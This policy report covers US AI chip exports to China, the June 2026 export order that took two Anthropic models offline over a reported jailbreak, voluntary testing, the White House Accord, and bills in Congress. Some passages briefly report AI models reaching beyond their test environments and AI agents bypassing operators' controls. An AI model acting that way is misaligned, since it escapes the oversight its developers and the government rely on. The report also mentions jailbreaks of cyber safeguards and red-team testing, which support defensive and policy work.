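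The new review also applied only to exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. A Chinese company that wanted H200s for its own data centre in Singapore still faced a presumption of denial, even though officials would have more trouble checking on the chips in China. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, calls it nearly impossible to verify who uses a chip once it is in China. An American exporter cannot confirm that a Chinese cloud company screens its customers, or see what those customers run.

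### How the chips compare

General Compute, a vendor of AI computing, lists the H200 at 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. The H100 has the same speed because it uses the same processor, but the H200 has more memory and faster access to it. The research firm SemiAnalysis gives 2,250 trillion for the B200, a Blackwell chip. Multiplying each figure in trillions by the bit length, 16, gives the chip's total processing performance (TPP).

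| Chip | Trillion operations a second at 16 bits | TPP | Compared with the H20 | Review for China from January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | Just under 150 | Just under 2,400 | 1 | Case by case |
| H200 | 989 | About 15,800 | More than 6 times | Case by case |
| B200 | 2,250 | 36,000 | About 15 times | Presumption of denial |

The B200 has more than twice the TPP of the H200, but a developer can make up for slower chips by buying more of them. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that opposed the sales, estimates in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) that a Chinese developer could match an American Blackwell training cluster with H200s at about 50 per cent higher cost. The H200 also comes close to Blackwell on many tasks when running finished models, where memory speed often matters most.

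That estimate is for 8-bit calculations. Blackwell chips, unlike the H200, can also work at 4-bit precision, so their advantage should grow as developers learn to use it.

### What BIS approved and what China received

On 19 November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee released licensing records covering December 2025 to 11 May 2026. Exporters, chiefly Nvidia and AMD, had asked to sell 3.4 million chips to Chinese customers, and BIS had approved 879,868, or about 26 per cent. Mathur, in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*, breaks down some of the approvals:

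- Tencent and a subsidiary could buy 150,000 chips, half from Nvidia and half from AMD.
- ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and a subsidiary had approval for about the same number, with the same split.
- Alibaba could buy 75,000 H200s. It had wanted about 950,000 chips, according to Eastland and Ford, in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*.

BIS also approved 43,000 chips for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. By November the Pentagon had listed Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD among the companies it accuses of helping China's military. The four companies account for 272,000 of the approved chips, or 31 per cent. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reported that Chris McGuire, a former American official, called this "astonishing" and doubted that the Commerce Department had carried out a serious security review.

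The criticism is strongest for Tencent, which the Pentagon had listed in January 2025. The Pentagon listed the other three in February 2026, soon withdrew that list, and named them again in June, after BIS had approved the licences. The Commerce Department replied that its January rule had added security requirements that applicants must meet to avoid a presumption of denial.

The approvals were large enough to matter for frontier training. If Alibaba ran 75,000 H200s at 40 per cent of their peak speed, the chips would perform about 3 × 10^19 operations a second and reach 10^26 operations, the old American reporting threshold, in about 39 days. In November 2026, BIS began to require a licence for chips in foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies when their computing power reaches a set level. The 75,000 H200s have roughly 100 times that much computing power.

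None of the approved chips had shipped by May (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). On 14 July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

Sales rose after that. Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from H200s in China in the three months to October, about 2.2 per cent of its data-centre revenue. If each chip sold for $30,000, that would be 80,000 chips, or about 9 per cent of the number approved by May. In mid-November Nvidia told investors that it had stopped all H200 shipments to China, including licensed ones.

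The Chinese government did much to slow early sales. After Trump's announcement in December 2025, regulators called an emergency meeting with Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent to ask how many H200s they wanted, according to The Daily Upside's *Nvidia H200 Exports Boost Odds of a World*. The government had already discouraged companies and publicly funded data centres from buying Nvidia chips, to help Chinese chipmakers. Within days of the announcement, David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said China was "rejecting" the H200. Chinese authorities first allowed sales in the quarter that ended in July.

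Chinese companies seem to have wanted the chips, since Nvidia and AMD applied to sell them 3.4 million. In December 2025, McGuire argued in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that China had almost certainly refused the H20 to bargain for something better. That may well explain the refusal, but China held back for months even when the United States did offer something better, so it probably also wanted to protect its own chipmakers.

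### Would sales keep Chinese developers dependent?

The administration's main strategic argument is that selling chips keeps Chinese developers tied to American technology. Developers write software for the chips they have, and moving it to a different company's chips takes work. If they can buy from Nvidia, fewer of them will adapt their software to chips from Huawei, its main Chinese competitor, and Huawei will earn less money to improve its products. Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, said that controlled H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Officials also thought Huawei already sold AI systems of comparable performance. If so, refusing to sell Nvidia's chips would mostly send customers to Huawei.

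McGuire disputed that Huawei is a viable competitor to Nvidia. Huawei tries to make up for weaker chips by linking hundreds of them into one system, but he estimated that it would make fewer than 5,000 of its 384-chip systems by 2027, compared with almost 300,000 comparable racks from Nvidia. He also estimated that Nvidia's best chip was about five times as powerful as Huawei's at the end of 2025 and would be 17 times as powerful by late 2027. Huawei did not plan to match Nvidia's H200 until the last quarter of 2027.

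If Huawei cannot make enough chips to meet Chinese demand, an imported H200 adds to China's computing power without replacing a Huawei chip. The Chinese government can also keep Huawei in business by requiring some customers to buy Chinese chips. The Congressional Research Service notes that China already pursues technological self-reliance and restricts foreign companies' access to its market as its own companies improve.

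Estimates of how much computing power the sales would add vary widely. IAPS considered exports of 890,000 chips, almost exactly the number BIS later approved, and concluded that they would raise China's total processing power by more than 250 per cent over its projected level for 2026. The Institute for Progress estimated that the January rule could allow at most a million chips, with about four times the computing power that China could manufacture that year.

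McGuire's more generous assumptions about Huawei give a lower figure. He assumed that Huawei would make a million chips in 2026, and its best chip has about 80 per cent of the H200's TPP. That output would equal at most 800,000 H200s, so the approved chips would still have more than doubled the new supply. If Huawei made two million chips, the approved chips would have increased it by more than half. Most of these estimates come from opponents of the sales, but even the lowest is large.

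The risk to the United States depends mostly on how many chips are sold, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued when the decision was new. A few hundred thousand H200s would help Chinese developers, but several million could remove much of the American advantage. The Institute for Progress estimated that without chip exports or smuggling, the United States would gain 21 to 49 times as much AI computing power as China from chips made in 2026. Unlimited H200 sales would cut that to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. The volume condition therefore mattered, even though it still allowed an enormous number of chips.

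China's reluctance to buy partly supports the dependence argument, since its government apparently feared that Nvidia would take customers from Huawei. But it also makes a strategy of dependence hard to carry out, because Chinese officials can let in enough American chips to relieve a shortage and still reserve part of the market for Huawei. If the United States later cut off supply, the chips already in China would keep working. Developers have used each recent generation of chips for frontier training for about four years.

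So the critics seem to have the better argument about large sales. But deliveries by October 2026 were probably too small to make China dependent or to close much of the gap in computing power.

### The legal objection to the revenue share

Under the Export Control Reform Act, "no fee may be charged in connection with" an application for an export licence. The Constitution also forbids taxes on exports. Several members of Congress objected to the 15 per cent arrangement on both grounds in a September 2025 letter, published by Rep. Linda Sánchez's office (2025).

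The administration collects the 25 per cent share differently, through an import tariff. Factories in Taiwan make the H200, so the testing condition requires Nvidia to bring China-bound chips into the United States first, where they incur the tariff. Trump imposed it on 14 January 2026 under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act, which lets the president "adjust the imports" of goods when they threaten national security. His proclamation exempts chips for American data centres, research, public agencies and most other domestic uses.

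*Trump’s Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them* (Dong 2026) argues that the tariff is really a licence fee. Trump justified it by the country's dependence on foreign chips, yet he exempted almost every chip that Americans would use. Routing H200s through the United States may even have weakened his constitutional position. Courts might decide that the ban on export taxes does not cover H20s, which could go straight from Taiwan to China, but H200s are exported from the United States.

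The government has a defence. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) points out that the tariff could encourage domestic production, because chips made in the United States would escape it. The Supreme Court has also said that Section 232 authorises tariffs. No court appears to have interpreted the ban on licence fees, so the outcome is uncertain. Still, Dong's argument seems stronger, because the tariff mainly affects chips that the government has agreed to let China buy.

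Nvidia has little reason to sue, since it could lose its licences if it won. Two of its shareholders went to court in Delaware in January 2026, but they asked only for company records. Dong thinks competing chipmakers, cloud companies and American chip buyers could all bring a case.

### What could justify charging for a licence?

The charge cannot be justified as a way to reduce catastrophic risk, because a model trained on an H200 is equally dangerous whether or not the Treasury received a quarter of the chip's value. Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic congressman, made a similar point about national security in August 2025, when he said the 15 per cent deal signalled to China and American allies that the country's principles were "negotiable for the right fee".

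BIS already had a cap on volume, which limits large purchases directly, though someone focused on rivalry with China might defend the charge as a way to discourage them too. If Nvidia absorbs the charge, Chinese buyers have no reason to order fewer chips. If the buyers pay it, Nvidia's chips become more expensive compared with Huawei's, which works against the dependence argument.

Commercial advantage comes closest to explaining the licensed sales, because a company that keeps 75 or 85 per cent of its revenue from those sales is better off than one that cannot sell at all. But a government that cared only about American sales would have approved the licences for free, so the charge looks more like a way to raise money. Trump said of the H20 deal that he wanted Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, "to pay us as a country something". The sums were modest, since a quarter of Nvidia's $2.4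 billion in H200 sales would be about $600 million.

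## Voluntary testing and the export order against Anthropic's models in June 2026

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order inviting AI developers to let the government test their most powerful models before release. The order said it did not authorise any licence requirement. Ten days later the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreigner could use two of its newest models, and the company switched them off for everyone. Officials had mostly used export law to keep chips from foreign buyers, but this licence requirement led to Americans losing access too, whether or not officials intended that.

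### The order of 2 June

The order followed Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Anthropic says Mythos has found thousands of them. The model can also work out how to exploit flaws, which shortens the time hackers need to prepare an attack. Defenders can use the same ability to find and patch flaws first, so it matters who gets such a model early.

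In early May the Commerce Department signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change from the administration's earlier focus on rapid innovation. According to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026), Trump planned to sign a nearly identical version of the June order later that month, and the White House had invited leading AI executives to the ceremony. He postponed it a few hours beforehand. A draft had given the government up to 90 days with a model before release, and the signed order cut this to 30.

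Much of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) is about defending computer systems. For example, it told officials to form a clearinghouse where the government, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure could find software flaws and decide which to patch first. Section 3 deals with frontier models, and it gave officials 60 days to produce two things:

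- a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities, which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use to decide which models count as "covered frontier models"
- a voluntary framework under which developers could ask whether a model was covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and help choose the "trusted partners" who would get it next

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, so the public might wait longer.

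Section 3 also states that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The Washington Times (2026) described this as a careful balance between early access and a clearance requirement. But the clause applies only to section 3. It does not forbid officials to require a licence under another law, and section 5 preserves agencies' existing legal powers.

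The new scheme improves on the reporting duty that Trump had revoked by measuring a model's abilities directly instead of estimating them from compute. But it is narrower, since it leaves out biological weapons and loss of control. The government also learns about a model later, because a benchmark can only test a model that already exists.

### The framework finalised in August

Officials went over the finished framework with companies at the White House on 4 August. They did not publish it, so its contents are known only from people who were briefed on it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) gave the main terms:

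- The framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it does not clearly define either condition.
- It leaves out open models and says that nothing in it should restrict them once they are public.
- During the government's review, the models stay in high-security environments, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who uses them.
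- Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review, and no single agency is in charge.

Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. This lets reviewers test something close to what the public will get, including its safeguards. But a company then learns of any serious problem late, when fixing it may delay the launch.

The exclusion of open models is hard to defend on safety grounds. A developer can withdraw a closed model or block an abusive customer, but it cannot recall weights that people have downloaded, so testing before release matters more for an open model than for an equally capable closed one. The exclusion fits better with the administration's wish for American open models to spread worldwide.

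Some of the secrecy is justified, because if the NSA published its tests, developers could train models to pass them and hackers could learn which abilities worry the government most. But officials also withheld the framework's ordinary terms, which the June order had not classified. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying that the terms being unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Fortune (2026) reported that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, while much of the industry still did not know which models it covered or who the trusted partners were. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

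### The directive of 12 June

None of this was in place when the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic. The company had just released Fable 5, which it offered to the public, and a related model called Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company received the directive at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick issued the directive in a letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Anthropic would need a licence to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to the text that News Times (2026) republished from Bloomberg. The order also covered "deemed exports", in which a company releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States. It therefore applied to a German student using Fable in Boston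 and to Anthropic's own foreign employees.

Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), and no reliable way to tell which of its users were foreign. A billing address shows roughly where a customer lives, but not the customer's citizenship, and a business in Ohio might have foreign staff. Anthropic therefore disabled both models for all customers, the only sure way to exclude every foreigner at such short notice. Its other models stayed available.

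### The government's concern and Anthropic's reply

Lutnick did not explain the threat in his letter. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass, or "jailbreak", the safeguards meant to stop people from using Fable for cyberattacks.

The company made several objections:

- **The evidence.** The government had described only one potential jailbreak, and only verbally. Anthropic said the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor software flaws that people already knew about, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same without a bypass.
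- **Earlier testing.** The American government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had helped Anthropic to attack Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours before launch. None had found a "universal" jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities.
- **The standard.** Anthropic suspects that no company can yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks. It tries to make them narrow or expensive and to catch attackers through monitoring, for which it keeps customers' data for 30 days. If one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, it argued, developers would have to stop releasing frontier models altogether.

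Anthropic had a large commercial interest in playing down the problem, and the government has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell how serious the jailbreak was. The objection about the standard is still strong. If officials thought this jailbreak was worse than those affecting rival models, they needed to explain why, at least to the company.

The export order also shows a limit of voluntary testing. Anthropic had given the government access to Fable for weeks before launch, much as the June order on voluntary testing calls for, but the government still acted against the model days after its release.

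### The legal basis

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, in which BIS privately tells one company that a particular transaction needs a licence. BIS normally announces licence requirements in public rules, but it has sent these letters fairly often for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains. The letters usually concern particular foreign buyers, but Lutnick's covered every foreigner.

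The letter relied on two provisions, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. A section of the Export Control Reform Act lets the government impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS require a licence when there is a risk that an item will reach foreign military-intelligence services.

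The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) thinks the concern about foreign military intelligence had some factual basis, given the models' reported offensive abilities. But section 744.22 is tied to specific countries, including China and Russia, and the firm says that using it to require a licence for every foreigner, in any country and for any purpose, is unprecedented. An Anthropic customer that used Fable and has employees in Canada asked a court to strike down the directive, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's authority.

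It is also unclear whether Anthropic exports anything when a foreigner uses its models, and an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog calls the question unsettled for prompts sent from abroad. BIS has long held that remote use of software is generally not an export. That suggests chatting with Fable isn't one either, since the user receives only text and the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. Even the Biden administration's control on model weights, which BIS had stopped enforcing, did not stop ordinary foreign customers from using an American model online. The directive seems to have a stronger legal basis for Anthropic's foreign engineers than for the public, since some of the engineers presumably had access to the weights or to details of how the models work.

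Members of Congress wrote to the Commerce Department on 18 June to ask about the order's legal basis and what it meant for other developers (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

### How access returned

The Commerce Department first let Anthropic bring back Mythos 5 for some users in late June. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). The models had been offline for 18 days.

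Lutnick said the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026). He did not give other developers a standard they could use to avoid the same treatment. Because the Department of War had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, some observers suspected that officials had singled the company out. Without a published reason, this is hard to rule out.

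### Can export law work as safety regulation?

The Commerce Department's export order cut off hundreds of millions of people from an American model within hours, and it required no new law. The government could not have done that with a survey under the Defense Production Act or with the voluntary testing framework.

The threat of another such letter may also make developers more cooperative. In late June OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a few trusted partners at the government's request, and officials approved access case by case. 高 (2026) reported this in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, for the Chinese outlet Yicai. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told the outlet that the arrangement was "soft compliance", because the programme is nominally voluntary but a company cannot really refuse once the White House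 decides that its model is a security risk. On this view the government had a kind of licensing power over frontier models by the summer of 2026, despite what Trump had signed on 2 June.

Export law has serious faults, though, as a way of preventing catastrophe. Its restrictions depend on the user's nationality. If Anthropic had been able to check citizenship, it could have kept Fable running for Americans, including criminals who knew the jailbreak, but a Canadian engineer at Anthropic would have needed a licence to work on the fix.

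The directive also came a few days after Fable's release, so anyone who wanted to misuse the model had already had time to try. BIS could send its letter earlier next time, but an export licence would still not cover training a model or letting American staff use it inside the company, and some of the dangers arise at those stages. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all disclosed incidents in 2026 in which models reached beyond their test environments, and an export licence would have done little to prevent them.

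The lack of a published standard may be the worst fault. A developer that does not know what counts as an unacceptable jailbreak cannot design its safeguards to prevent one. Without a standard, courts and the public also cannot easily tell a safety decision from a political one. Before the August meeting, five Democratic senators complained that companies needed clear rules instead of shifting ad hoc directives. Just Security argues that Commerce may have to send private, one-off orders unless the government is willing to consider broader safety rules.

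Export law gives the government a powerful way to stop a model in an emergency, but it is a poor substitute for safety regulation. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. The episode also suggests that a lack of legal power was not the only reason oversight at home was light. Officials found a way to stop an American model when they wanted to, although they might have lost in court if they had kept the order in place.

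### The White House Accord of 29 September

After a summer of such incidents, the administration turned to promises from the companies. On 29 September, Trump and six executives signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft, which had signed a testing agreement in May, did not sign the accord.

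Each company committed itself to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and that keep it from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and makes sure that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
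4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and sees that the company acts on them.

These commitments go further than Biden's reporting duty in one respect, because the companies are to monitor their models during training and bring in an outside auditor. The Accord also addresses models that break into systems without being told to, which the export directive could not have addressed.

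The Accord's weakness is that nobody outside the company can enforce it. It creates no regulatory requirements, and Trump called it "morally binding". It names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so each company can choose its own. The reports go to the company's own board, and none of the four layers requires the company to show them to the government. The signatories did accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

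### The Super Intelligence Force and the first deadlines

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. The other members are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research and engineering, and the director of the government's personnel office. The Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

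Trump said he had formed the Force following the Accord, but nothing the White House had released by then gave it a role in enforcing the companies' promises, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*. Its main task is to coordinate federal efforts to keep the United States ahead in AI. It is also to review how companies report hacks and other incidents, and it has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and how the government should respond (STL.News, *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy*, 2026). Counted from the announcement, that report would be due at the start of February 2027. Clayton has said that the group will consider what Congress could do and that "the risk of not being first is high", which repeats the argument about rivalry with China.

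CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, would be an obvious body to check whether the companies keep their word. By the autumn, however, it had a budget of only $10 million a year and no permanent leader, and it had stopped publishing its research, according to an Associated Press report in Broadband Breakfast, *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Two former officials said its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared the White House would soften CAISI's findings to suit the industry, while others thought being closer to the president might bring the centre more money and influence.

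The centre, renamed CAISSI to include "super intelligence", helped write ten practices for handling incidents in which AI agents bypass their operators' controls during training or testing. The practices include shutting down the unwanted behaviour, confirming that the agents are contained before they resume work, and notifying the government. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* notes that the practices are also voluntary.

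The Accord got its first deadlines on 3 December, when members of the Force met the signatories, with SpaceX attending in place of xAI. By 31 December 2026 the companies are to form their internal teams, hire external auditors and announce how they will implement their technical controls. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for those controls and "will aim" to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance, as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported. They will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026). These dates let outsiders check whether a company has done what it promised, but the Accord provides no penalty for missing them.

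## Chip-export bills and frontier AI bills in Congress

Congress could give promises like those in the White House Accord the force of law. By December 2026 its members had proposed several bills that would make frontier developers test their models, report incidents or submit to audits, but none was close to passing. Three bills that would tighten controls on chip exports were about to go into the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes.

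### The chip bill that failed in 2025

The GAIN AI Act would have made chipmakers serve American customers before exporting to China and other countries of concern. Its sponsor, the Republican senator Jim Banks, got it into the defence bill for fiscal 2026 that the Senate passed, but the two chambers left it out of the final text they negotiated. Khawam (2026), in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*, attributes the omission to lobbying by the White House and Nvidia.

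Banks's office says the administration put the bill's core principles into its January 2026 rule on H200 sales, which requires exporters to certify that the sales will not disadvantage American customers.

### The AI Overwatch Act

Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI Overwatch Act in December 2025, shortly after Trump announced the H200 sales. His committee approved an amended version 42 to 2 on 21 January 2026. The bill sorts advanced chips into two groups, as Khawam explains.

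The first group includes the H200. If BIS wanted to license 75,000 H200s for Alibaba, it would have to notify two congressional committees at least 30 days beforehand, or 60 days during the summer recess. Congress could use that time to pass a joint resolution blocking the sale. The president could veto the resolution, and overriding the veto would take two thirds of each chamber. Mast copied this procedure from the law on arms sales, under which members have introduced about 300 such resolutions and never stopped a sale.

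The notice may matter more than the vote. For arms sales, the State Department usually consults the committees informally first and holds a sale back if a senior member objects. The Commerce Department might start doing the same with chips. At the least, Congress would hear about a large sale before approval, whereas the licensing records that Mast's committee released in November 2026 covered decisions at least six months old.

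The second group consists of chips more powerful than the H200, such as Nvidia's Blackwell generation. BIS would have to refuse licences for these, with no waiver. The same would apply to weaker chips that met the first group's processing thresholds and went on the market after 1 January 2026, so that Nvidia could not design another chip to fit just under the limit. The committee's version would also cancel existing licences and freeze new ones until shortly after the administration sent Congress a strategy for staying ahead of China.

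Banks and Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren sponsored a Senate version. According to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), it would extend Trump's ban on the most advanced chips for 18 months. For less advanced chips, the Commerce Department would certify to Congress that a sale would not reduce American supply, break controls on users or give anyone unauthorised remote access.

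Reports conflict on how long the final ban would last. Lau and colleagues wrote on 1 December that the updated bill would ban sales permanently. Bloomberg reporter Maggie Eastland wrote a few days later that the ban would last at least 18 months. Her report is more recent and matches Banks's summary from July, so a temporary ban seems more likely, but only the published text can confirm this. If an 18-month ban began in December 2026, it would end around June 2028, while Trump was still in office.

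Trump already opposes selling Blackwell chips to China, but he can change his mind, as his administration did over the H20. Even a temporary ban written into law would block sales of the best chips for as long as it lasted.

The sponsors' reasons are almost entirely about China. Banks spoke of an "AI race with the Chinese Communist Party" that would decide global military superiority. Mast said the bill "keeps America's advanced AI chips out of the hands of Chinese commie spies", as quoted in Ripon Advance's *House Foreign Affairs Committee passes Mast’s AI OVERWATCH Act*.

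### Tracking chips and restricting tools

The Chip Security Act, sponsored in the House by Republican Bill Huizenga and Democrat Bill Foster, addresses smuggling. It would require the Commerce Department to mandate a mechanism for tracking the location or monitoring the inventory of advanced chips sent abroad. The White House's 2025 action plan had only recommended exploring location checks.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chipmakers, calls such mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia weakened that objection on 30 November 2026, when it said it would require foreign companies that specialise in renting out AI chips to install software that can track the chips. This shows that tracking can work with a cooperative customer. A smuggler might disable the software, so the harder technical question is whether a chip can provide evidence of its location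 that its owner cannot fake.

The MATCH Act covers chipmaking machines, many of which come from Dutch and Japanese companies. American officials would first negotiate with allies for matching restrictions, and would then have to impose American controls on foreign companies. An earlier version would have stopped companies such as the Dutch toolmaker ASML from servicing restricted machines already in China. The version that negotiators accepted would let companies service those machines with American permission.

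China accounts for about 20 per cent of ASML's revenue, so this change benefits the company financially. It also gives the administration discretion, which officials could use leniently, much as they did with the H200.

### The case against the three bills

A former congressman makes the opponents' argument in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). In 1998 he voted for a defence bill that put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and advertising them as free of American controls. The American industry suffered, and he fears the same will happen with chips. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

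Khawam instead cites the same 1998 law as evidence that Congress has the constitutional power to overrule a president who loosens export controls. Both arguments can be right, since a restriction can be constitutional and still be a mistake.

The satellite comparison is a fair warning about long-term harm. It applies less well to chips in the near term, because European companies could already build good satellites, while China has struggled to make enough advanced chips for its own developers. Huawei's growth is also weak evidence against new controls, because the Chinese government was steering buyers away from Nvidia. The MATCH Act is meant to address this problem by making it harder for China to build a rival industry. The argument is stronger against tracking, which would also affect customers in friendly countries. A buyer in Brazil or Poland, for example, might prefer a Chinese chip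 that does not report its location to an American company.

### What happened on 3 December

By mid-October the House had passed its defence bill for fiscal 2027, and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved the Senate's version, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). The Senate's version contained all three chip bills. As in 2025, negotiators could have dropped them.

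Eastland reported that this time House and Senate leaders had agreed to include the bills, and that the last approval they needed was from Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee. Scott gave it on 3 December. The three bills were then very likely to become law, but neither chamber had voted on the final text. The negotiators had not yet released it, so it was unclear whether the 30-day review in Mast's version had survived.

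### The bills on American developers

The strictest of the main domestic bills, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, predates the AI Overwatch Act. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it in September 2025. It would create a compulsory testing programme in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer that refused to take part could not release its model, and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day if it did so anyway. The department would use what it learned to propose permanent rules to Congress, but the bill itself sets no score that a model must reach. The bill does not appear to have left committee.

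In June 2026 a bipartisan group led by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The draft would have required frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in property damage. The plan would also have had to cover the security of model weights and the danger that a model used inside the company might evade oversight. Fines could have reached $1 million a day.

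In return, states would have lost the power to regulate the development of AI models for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the reaction. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake", and his group paid for advertisements against it in Trahan's home state. The Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to loss of control but also opposed preemption.

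Obernolte and Trahan turned the draft into the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, as Biden's reporting duty did, but it would add:

- independent audits and continuing safety assessments
- reports to the government when something goes wrong
- a power for the commerce secretary to suspend or restrict work on a model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk"

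The emergency power is the closest these bills come to an export licence. Unlike the June 2026 directive against Anthropic, it could stop a company from training a model or using it internally, as well as from releasing it. But an exporter has to wait for permission, while a developer could go ahead unless the secretary found an imminent danger, and the secretary might learn of the danger too late.

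A clause in the bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. States could still apply their general laws and their rules for people who use AI. The clause was narrower than the June draft, but critics of preemption still had reason to oppose it.

On 19 November, after the Democrats had won the midterm elections, Trahan released an outline that reversed the clause. States could keep any law that protected people better than the federal one, which would override only weaker laws. According to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues summarise, she also wanted broader incident reporting, and disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead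 without him. She had not released the full text by the end of November.

The table compares how far the main bills had got by early December 2026.

| Bill | Main sponsors | Stage and votes | Opposition or main dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | Banks (R) | Passed the Senate in the 2025 defence bill; negotiators removed it | Nvidia and the White House |
| AI Overwatch Act | Mast (R); Banks (R) and Warren (D) | House committee, 42–2; cleared for the defence bill | Nvidia's chief executive; David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser |
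| Chip Security Act | Huizenga (R), Foster (D) | In the Senate's defence bill; cleared for the final one | Chip industry groups, over feasibility |
| MATCH Act | Ricketts (R) | In the Senate's defence bill; cleared for the final one | Industry groups, over lost sales |
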